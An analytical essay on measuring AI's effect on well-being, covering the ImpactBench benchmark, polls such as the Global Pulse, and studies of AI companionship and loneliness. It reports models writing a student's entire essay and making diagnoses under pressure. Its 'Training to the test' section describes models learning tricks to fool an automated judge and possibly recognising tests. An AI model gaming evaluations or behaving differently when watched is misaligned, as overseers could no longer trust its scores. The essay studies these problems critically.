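The project grew out of a workshop in October 2025, where 80 experts from over 40 institutions drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, according to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*. The team then invited experts to submit benchmarks and adapted existing ones, including Gloo's. The first release combines 26 of these benchmarks.

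Suppose an educator argues that students learn less when AI does their thinking for them. The team first turns this claim into metrics, each describing one behaviour that a reader could spot in a conversation. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, and the team's experts revised, merged or removed them. This produced 460 positive metrics, which a model passes by showing a desirable behaviour, and 349 negative metrics, which it passes by avoiding a harmful one.

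Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote three scenarios for each metric, and the team adapted each one for a teenager and an adult. In one example, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the model to choose. The scenario also includes instructions for when the learner should apply pressure, for instance by mentioning at the third turn that enrolment is about to close.

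Claude Sonnet 5 then plays the learner for up to six turns, adapting to the replies and trying new tactics if the first ones fail. GPT-5.6 Luna then reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred, without being told whether that behaviour is good or bad. In this example, the behaviour is inviting the learner to think the options through, so a comparison that the tested model wrote by itself would not count.

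With 809 metrics and six scenarios each, every model had 4,854 conversations, which makes 48,540 for all ten.

### What the ten models did

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Psychological | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Physical | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Social | 68.4% | 55.7% |
| Best for avoiding harm: privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
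| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Worst for both: learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

On health, models usually gave useful information, but they also made diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a clinician. On learning, they often did the student's work. Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a simulated student for ideas for a psychology paper, then wrote the whole essay under pressure, "ready to paste in".

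These percentages don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. The team's experts thought 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't establish that AI is better at helping people than at avoiding harm, because the two sets of metrics test different behaviours. Conversation length may also affect the gap. Suppose the judge counts a behaviour if it appears in any reply. A model with a one-in-ten chance of doing something harmful in each reply would avoid it throughout six replies 53% of the time. A model with a one-in-six chance of doing something desirable in each reply would do it at least once in 67% of six-reply conversations. With twelve replies, these figures would be 28% and 89%, with no change in how the model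 behaves. This example exaggerates the effect, because the real judge follows more detailed rules for mixed conversations.

Overall, models avoided harm 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. But with teenagers they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence. Each of these larger gaps comes from a single metric with 30 conversations per age group, so the differences are eight and six conversations. Among 809 metrics, some gaps of this size would probably appear by chance.

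### How far to trust the judge

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so agreement was 33.3 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.667.

The experts reviewed only 162 conversations. Just 36 of those had more than one reviewer, so the "majority" verdict on any of the others would be one person's. When experts judged the same conversation, pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least on whether a model had helped a learner work towards an answer in stages. Models also scored worst on learning, so the benchmark's most striking result concerns a behaviour that experts find hard to recognise.

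The judge isn't fully consistent either. When it assessed the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them.

Random mistakes do less damage than bias. If the judge were wrong at random in one case out of six, a true gap of 30 points between two models would shrink to about 20, but the better model would normally stay ahead. Bias could change the order, and there is some reason to worry about it. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations, including its own. These three ranked fourth, third and second for desirable behaviour, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same company as the judge. They may simply be the best models. The team could check for bias by having models from other companies judge a sample of the conversations again.

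### Weighing benefits against harms

Suppose model A scores 80 for promoting good and 45 for avoiding harm, while model B scores 65 and 55.

| | Promoting good | Avoiding harm | Average with equal weights | Average if avoiding harm counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 56.7 |
| Model B | 65 | 55 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

B ranks first when avoiding harm counts more than 1.5 times as much as promoting good. The scores can't determine whether avoiding harm should count that much. A crisis helpline would probably put the ratio well above 1.5, while a design studio might not. Any single score implies a rate at which more help makes up for more harm, just as the HDI implies a price for a year of life.

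MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says the benchmark has no single weighting and doesn't name a best model. But the label opens with a grade for "overall impact". In an example from Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69).

Each model's number matches the share of its conversations that it passed. This gives promoting good 57% of the weight, because the benchmark has 460 positive metrics and 349 negative ones. With those weights, model A would score 64.9 and model B 60.7.

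ImpactBench also counts every failure equally, so calling a user by a pet name lowers a model's score as much as mishandling a sign of suicide risk. mPACT, a benchmark from the company mpathic, gives more weight to higher-risk scenarios and uses trained clinicians, rather than a model, to rate the replies.

The label would be better without the overall grade. A parent choosing a homework helper might pick Luna over Sonnet for its overall B−, but further down the label, Luna gets an F for promoting learning and Sonnet gets a D−. The parent needs to see those grades more than a 0.02 difference in overall score that puts Luna in the B range and Sonnet in the C range.

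### How far the ranking moves

The relative weight given to benefits and harms matters much less for the ten real models than in the invented example, because models that did well at promoting good usually also did well at avoiding harm. GPT-5.6 Terra led on both, so it ranks first under any weighting. Changing the weights could reverse the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs of models. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 beats Grok 4.6 unless avoiding harm counts at least 3.6 times as much as promoting good.

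The weights of the 26 source benchmarks matter more. The main results count every conversation equally, so a benchmark with more metrics has more influence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated scores that count every benchmark equally. This left the ranking of models for promoting good unchanged but changed the ranking for avoiding harm.

| Model | Harm avoided, conversations count equally | Harm avoided, benchmarks count equally |
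|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B also swapped sixth and seventh place.

Neither method is clearly right. Two sources, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics, so they dominate the first column. In the second column, a benchmark with a single negative metric counts as much as the Stanford list, which has 109. Each model had only six conversations on such a metric, and a different verdict on one of them would have moved Luna from fourth to third.

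The team also removed each benchmark in turn. Terra's lead over Luna for promoting good was only 0.2 points, and it disappeared when either KORA or the Stanford list was removed. Its lead for avoiding harm remained whichever benchmark was removed.

Rankings on individual benchmarks differ far more. GLM-5.2 came ninth overall for promoting good but first on a benchmark of creative support. The broad split between stronger and weaker models is more reliable. The same five models ranked highest for avoiding harm with both methods, averaging 64.5% against 41.7% for the rest. People can therefore use the label to avoid a weak model, but not to choose between two models ranked next to each other.

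### Who chooses the metrics

Clinicians, teachers, lawyers, researchers and people with relevant personal experience can propose metrics without knowing how to program. Under MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission*, contributors must define the behaviour, cite evidence that it matters for human flourishing, write messages that might provoke it, and supply a yes-or-no question for the judge, with examples of both answers. The Lab may reject incomplete submissions and may later merge similar ones. Contributors can't withdraw a benchmark after submitting it.

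Anyone can propose a metric, but the ImpactBench team verifies each submission and turns it into the final metrics. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, and two of the tested models are Google's. Neither reached the top five, so there is no sign of favouritism.

Requiring evidence keeps out passing worries but favours harms that researchers have already studied. A father who notices that his daughter no longer asks him for help would have to find research showing that this matters. Contributors also influence the weights without meaning to. If one group divides a concern into ten metrics and another group writes one metric for a different concern, the first concern counts ten times as much in the main results.

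Some of the experts' choices are debatable. In one conversation, a simulated user was deciding whether to move away from family and friends for a job with better prospects. When the user grew frustrated with conditional advice and demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The team treats this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user, but many people would want a friend to answer that way. Similarly, someone who can't afford a doctor may be better off with a chatbot's diagnosis than with none.

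The outside reviewers also had doubts, asking whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful and whether online friends count as "real-world" connection. They found the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

Experts are still better than users at spotting some harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, but they are less well placed to decide how much convenience someone should give up to avoid that loss. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a separate benchmark in development that will test whether AI makes people better or worse at handling conflict.

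### What the label measures

ImpactBench scores how models behave, without observing effects on anyone's life. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes a test of supporting independence may not make anyone more independent. MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* likewise warns that the scores are not "a prediction for every person or conversation". However, the label grades models on whether they promote "learning & skill development", which sounds like an outcome for users.

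The comparison with food labels is also loose. A food label describes the product in the packet, but ImpactBench tested models through the interface that software developers use. Apps such as ChatGPT add instructions, memory and safeguards that can change how a model behaves.

Research with real people partly supports the scores. The label's web page cites a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI made people's real social interactions feel less satisfying. It also cites Leong and colleagues, who found that personalised learning material motivated students more than standard examples did, but that their vocabulary scores were about the same. So a behaviour that experts consider good for learning may not help students learn more.

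A randomised trial could test the link directly. Researchers could write instructions that raise a model's ImpactBench score for learning, give half of a group of pupils the improved version for a term and the other half the usual one, then test everyone without AI. Because both halves would use the same model, any difference would come from its behaviour. The trial would need roughly 1,600 pupils in each half to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of two weeks without AI on loneliness. The Media Lab has helped run a similar trial, which randomly assigned people to versions of ChatGPT.

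Similar trials could test the scores for emotional dependence against loneliness, and those for health advice against people's health. If pupils learned more from the higher-scoring version, that would be evidence that the learning grade measures learning. If patients did no worse when a model offered diagnoses, the team should drop the metric on diagnoses. Trials that also measured life satisfaction would help to set the weights, because they would show on one scale how much each behaviour matters to people.

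### Training to the test

A developer could easily train a model to get a better label. The metrics, scenarios and transcripts are public, and the technical documentation, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, explains how to run the whole process. The developer could use the judge's verdicts as a reward signal in training, as OpenAI did with users' ratings.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want developers to use the failures in training, and users would benefit if models really stopped writing students' essays. But a model could also learn easier ways to score well, such as ending every reply with "What matters most to you here?" Users would soon learn to ignore the question, but it might still satisfy a judge looking for an invitation to reflect, even if the model had just told the user what to do.

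Changing a model's instructions may raise its score. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that on HumaneBench, one of the 26 sources, many models did better when told to prioritise humane principles. Most became harmful when told to disregard users' well-being, so another company can undo the improvement by writing different instructions. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The team checked the conversations for leaked instructions but could not tell how far the models knew they were being tested.

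Because a model writes the scenarios, the Lab could cheaply produce a new set for each release and keep it secret until it publishes the scores. That would stop developers from training on the exact scenarios, but a model could still learn tricks that fool the judge, such as the closing question. The Lab would therefore also need to change judges from time to time and repeat the trials with real users. If learning scores rose every year while pupils' results without AI stayed flat, developers would probably be training their models to score well on the test.

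## Asking the public whether AI is making life better

Pollsters can ask real people how AI is affecting their lives, including people who never use it, whereas ImpactBench tests AI models on simulated users. The Collective Intelligence Project runs such surveys every two months in dozens of countries, using a set of indicators it calls the Global Pulse.

### What the Global Pulse asks

Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* groups the survey questions into adoption, trust and expected effects. The adoption questions cover how often people notice AI systems, whether their employers expect them to use AI, and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. The trust questions cover how much people trust their family doctor, faith leader, elected representatives and AI chatbot to act in their best interest. The questions on effects cover whether people think chatbots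 and autonomous agents are worth their risks, and whether they expect AI to make things such as free time and the cost of living better or worse over the next decade.

Asking people about their acquaintances covers more lives than asking about themselves, but the answers are easy to misread. If 1% of workers had lost a job to automation and everyone knew 100 workers, about 63% of people would know someone affected. At 5%, almost everyone would, so the indicator could hardly rise any further. The Project also reports that one in seven people has a friend with "reality-distorting" experiences from AI. If each person has 50 friends they know well enough to notice this, that implies only about 0.3% of people have had such experiences.

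The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* brings together seven rounds of answers from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust AI chatbots | 55% |
| Trust AI companies | About 34% |
| Use AI for emotional support at least monthly | 67% |
| Feel more certain of their beliefs after using AI | 44.5% (4.8% feel less certain) |
| Expect AI to improve community well-being | 53% (23% expect it to do harm) |
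| Expect AI to make good jobs more available | 28% (55% expect the opposite) |

Jackson points out that people usually trust an institution about as much as they trust its services, and worries that chatbots seem to care about their users but, unlike doctors, have no duty to them. The 21-point gap in trust between chatbots and their makers is too large to be chance. But trust is a poor sign of benefit, because it would rise if chatbots became more accurate and might also rise if they flattered people more.

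The Project's best-known result has circulated in two versions. The index reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials. If the newsletter is right, as few as 30% could trust a chatbot but not officials, because people can trust both. Its version is probably accurate, since Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* also gives a difference of 30%.

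The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of people asked agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Project nevertheless wrote in *A global snapshot of trust and AI* that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could do so.

### Who answers

The Project describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe", but does not explain in its summaries how it finds them. One 2025 round had 1,052 participants, who answered in seven languages. They were spread across 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country, which is far too few to compare countries. Because participants answered through an online interface that uses AI, the survey leaves out people without internet access and may put off people who dislike AI.

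Two thirds of the Project's participants use AI for emotional support every month, but YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* found that only 15% of Australians had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. Australia isn't typical of the world, and someone might count advice on a stressful week as emotional support without having shared any feelings. Even so, the difference is so large that the Project's sample probably contains too many keen users.

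A sample with too many AI users would make the trust figure too high. For example, if 60% of adults use AI and 55% of them trust chatbots, but only 15% of other adults do, a survey of users alone gives 55% and a survey of all adults gives 39%. A lopsided sample can still show changes in trust over time, as long as the Project recruits people the same way every time.

### Can the public weigh the trade-offs?

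Jackson argues that "no single statistic" can show whether AI is making things better or worse, and that the Global Pulse lets the public say how they weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. The argument has some force, because the public didn't choose the weights in the HDI or in ImpactBench's overall grade. A mother who uses a chatbot to fill in benefit forms, and worries that her son uses it for his homework, knows how much each matters to her. Asking her also gives her a say, as Britain gave the public when it consulted them on national well-being.

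However, she can weigh only what she knows about, and she can't know what her son would have learned without AI, or whether her employer would have hired more people. Specialists find the question hard too. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues asked well-being researchers whether advances in AI since 2000 had improved human well-being overall (*Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, 2025). Most neither agreed nor disagreed, and the economist David Blanchflower wrote that there was "little evidence either way".

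People's answers also depend on what they think AI will be able to do. Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason about jobs in the same way but disagree about the technology, so averaging their answers would combine different forecasts rather than different values.

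Publishing the public's judgment also reduces it to a single statistic. The Project's participants were hopeful about community well-being but pessimistic about good jobs, so whoever chooses the headline question determines whether the public appears optimistic.

### How wording, samples and dates move the answer

Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys of US adults. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. The table combines Roser's figures with ones from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. The last two rows may come from different survey waves than the ones Roser used.

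| Pollster | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether they feel more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg | AI's effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos | AI's effect on society today | 35% | 10% |

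Much of the difference comes from the middle answer. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. If they had been made to pick a side and had split evenly, about 71% would have been concerned and 28% excited, a ratio of about two and a half to one instead of nearly six to one. Pew also offers "Not sure" on some questions about AI, and its researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of respondents choose it.

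Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults younger than 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was only 3% when Pew put the same question to randomly recruited people. All five surveys Roser used recruited people at random, so their agreement on the direction is good evidence about American opinion.

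Whether people are interviewed by telephone or online can also affect their answers. Blanchflower (2025) examined a survey of 22 countries that used both methods. Well-being rose with age in the online answers and fell with age in the telephone answers. A pollster who switched methods halfway through a study of AI could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in people's lives.

The trend in public opinion depends on the starting year and the survey chosen. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. But it had already reached 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, although AI has become far more capable. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the past year, while Pew's figure rose by only 2 points.

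International survey results depend just as clearly on which question is asked. In September 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Six days earlier, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) had reported a Pew survey that also covered 37 countries. These results are compatible, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to eliminate jobs.

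Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Some of this difference may have little to do with AI. In Gallup's survey, negative feelings prevailed only in the US, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, suggested in Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that people who already live with worry and stress may bring those feelings to questions about AI.

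### Opinions about AI and reports of one's own life

Americans are much more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. In a May 2026 survey of US adults, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people and 64% expected it to undermine people's sense of purpose. Most people were positive about their own use, saying, for example, that chatbots had helped them learn new things or given better advice than they might have got from family or friends. But 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated.

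Journalists easily confuse questions about the country with questions about people's own lives. The Annenberg survey asked about AI's effect on the United States, and 42% expected it to be negative. ScienceBlog appears to have covered the same survey under the title *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, although 42% is not a majority and the question was about the country.

What people report about their own lives is better evidence of what AI has done so far than their opinions about its effect on society, which also reflect news and politics. But these personal reports give little weight to serious harms that fall on a few people. If an AI phone line saves 100 customers five minutes each and one call centre worker loses a job, a survey of all 101 would record 100 small gains and one loss. The customers may well know about the lost job but mention it only when asked about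 AI's effect on society.

A good survey would therefore ask everyone specific questions about their own lives, such as whether AI has saved them time or caused them to lose work in the past month, and how large the effect was. Anthropic's survey asks some questions of this type, but only of people who have kept using Claude.

### Young people who use AI as a friend

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

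A link between AI use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may take time away from friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. The researchers warned that they couldn't tell from their findings which of these applied. The same link can appear even when AI makes people less lonely, as it does in an invented group of 1,000 young people.

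| | Use AI as a friend | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| People | 330 | 670 |
| Lonely before any of them used AI | 150 (45%) | 150 (22%) |
| Lonely now | 120 (36%) | 150 (22%) |

In this example, AI has ended the loneliness of 30 people and harmed nobody. But a survey taken now would show only the bottom row, where loneliness is much more common among people who use AI as a friend. The survey could have shown the same row if loneliness had started at different levels and AI had made 30 of its users lonely.

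The survey also asked people how well their ways of coping with loneliness work. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely, and people rated scrolling almost as helpful as seeing a friend in person. But those with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Someone may correctly report that scrolling helped for an hour without being able to tell whether it helped over a year.

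*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to well-being than online habits were. Gallup presented the study on a page titled *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*. If the social media company Pinterest helped pay for the work, it had an interest in that result. The result could still be right, since poverty and an unsafe home are well-known causes of unhappiness.

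### Following the same people

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times. They can then check whether people become lonelier after they start using AI as a friend, and whether people use it more after becoming lonelier. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones also removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It also tracked major life events, since a divorce, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), a newspaper article about the study, gave "a pretty clear no" to the question of whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely. Its headline made the stronger claim that talking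 to a chatbot makes people lonelier. The article's answer would also be true if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

Research on social media shows the value of a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive use of social media and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the researchers found no similar cycle for anxiety. A single survey could not have distinguished compulsive use leading to depressive symptoms from the reverse.

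Panels still can't prove cause. Something the researchers didn't ask about may change both AI use and loneliness, and if the interviews are months apart, an effect that takes days will be hard to see. An experiment avoids the first problem, but experiments have so far covered different people. Zhao and colleagues showed that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but 84% of their participants used it mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

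Repeating a survey with new people each time is a weaker method, because it shows how the country changed but not how any individual did. YouGov reported that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people were using chatbots in more personal ways. Chatbots are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because only 15% of Australians had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with one. Even if all of them had started after September, two thirds would have had to stop being lonely as a result to produce a 10-point fall.

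#### Adding AI to national surveys

There is still little data on both AI use and life satisfaction for the same people, as Luna Carmeno and colleagues' review showed. National statistics offices that already run a panel survey could collect it cheaply by adding a few questions about AI.

The questions would have to cover what people use AI for and how much. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that people who use the internet for communication, news, learning or creating content tend to be more satisfied with life, while those who use it for social media, gaming or browsing for fun tend to be less satisfied. At very high rates of use, every activity was associated with lower satisfaction. After Babel's *Is The Gallup World Poll Reliable?* criticises that poll for asking whether people have internet access but not how heavily they use it. A yes-or-no question about AI would have the same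 flaw, because it would group someone who asks for a recipe once a month with someone who talks to an AI companion for four hours a day.

### Getting used to AI

Even a panel could miss a real effect if people adapt to it. The economist Paul Frijters told Barrington-Leigh and colleagues that AI had so far mostly brought convenience, and that this matters little for well-being because people get what they want faster, "leaving more time to want more".

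Suppose AI cuts a nurse's paperwork by an hour a day. Her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, then drifts back to 6 over two years as going home on time starts to feel normal. A survey in the third year would show no benefit, although she still has the extra hour. Adaptation can also hide harm. A man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends may still rate his life at 7. Nussbaum worried about this kind of adaptation.

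One reply is that people don't adapt to everything. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs regained only part of their former satisfaction, even after they found work again. If AI caused lasting unemployment, then, the effect should show up in measures of life satisfaction.

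Another reply is that her return to 6 may be accurate. If the nurse feels no better than before, perhaps the hour mattered less than she expected. This is harder to accept, because she might spend the hour with her children and would be upset to lose it. Life satisfaction is a good indicator of how her life is going, but it shouldn't be the only one. A survey could also ask how long she worked yesterday, how well she slept and when she last saw a friend, since those answers don't depend on what she has come to expect.

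It also helps to start the survey before the change. Interviewing the nurse before the AI system arrives, and again after one month, one year and three years, would show both the rise and the return. It is too late to do this for people who already use AI, but still possible for pupils whose schools are about to introduce AI tutors, or for older people about to get their first AI companion.
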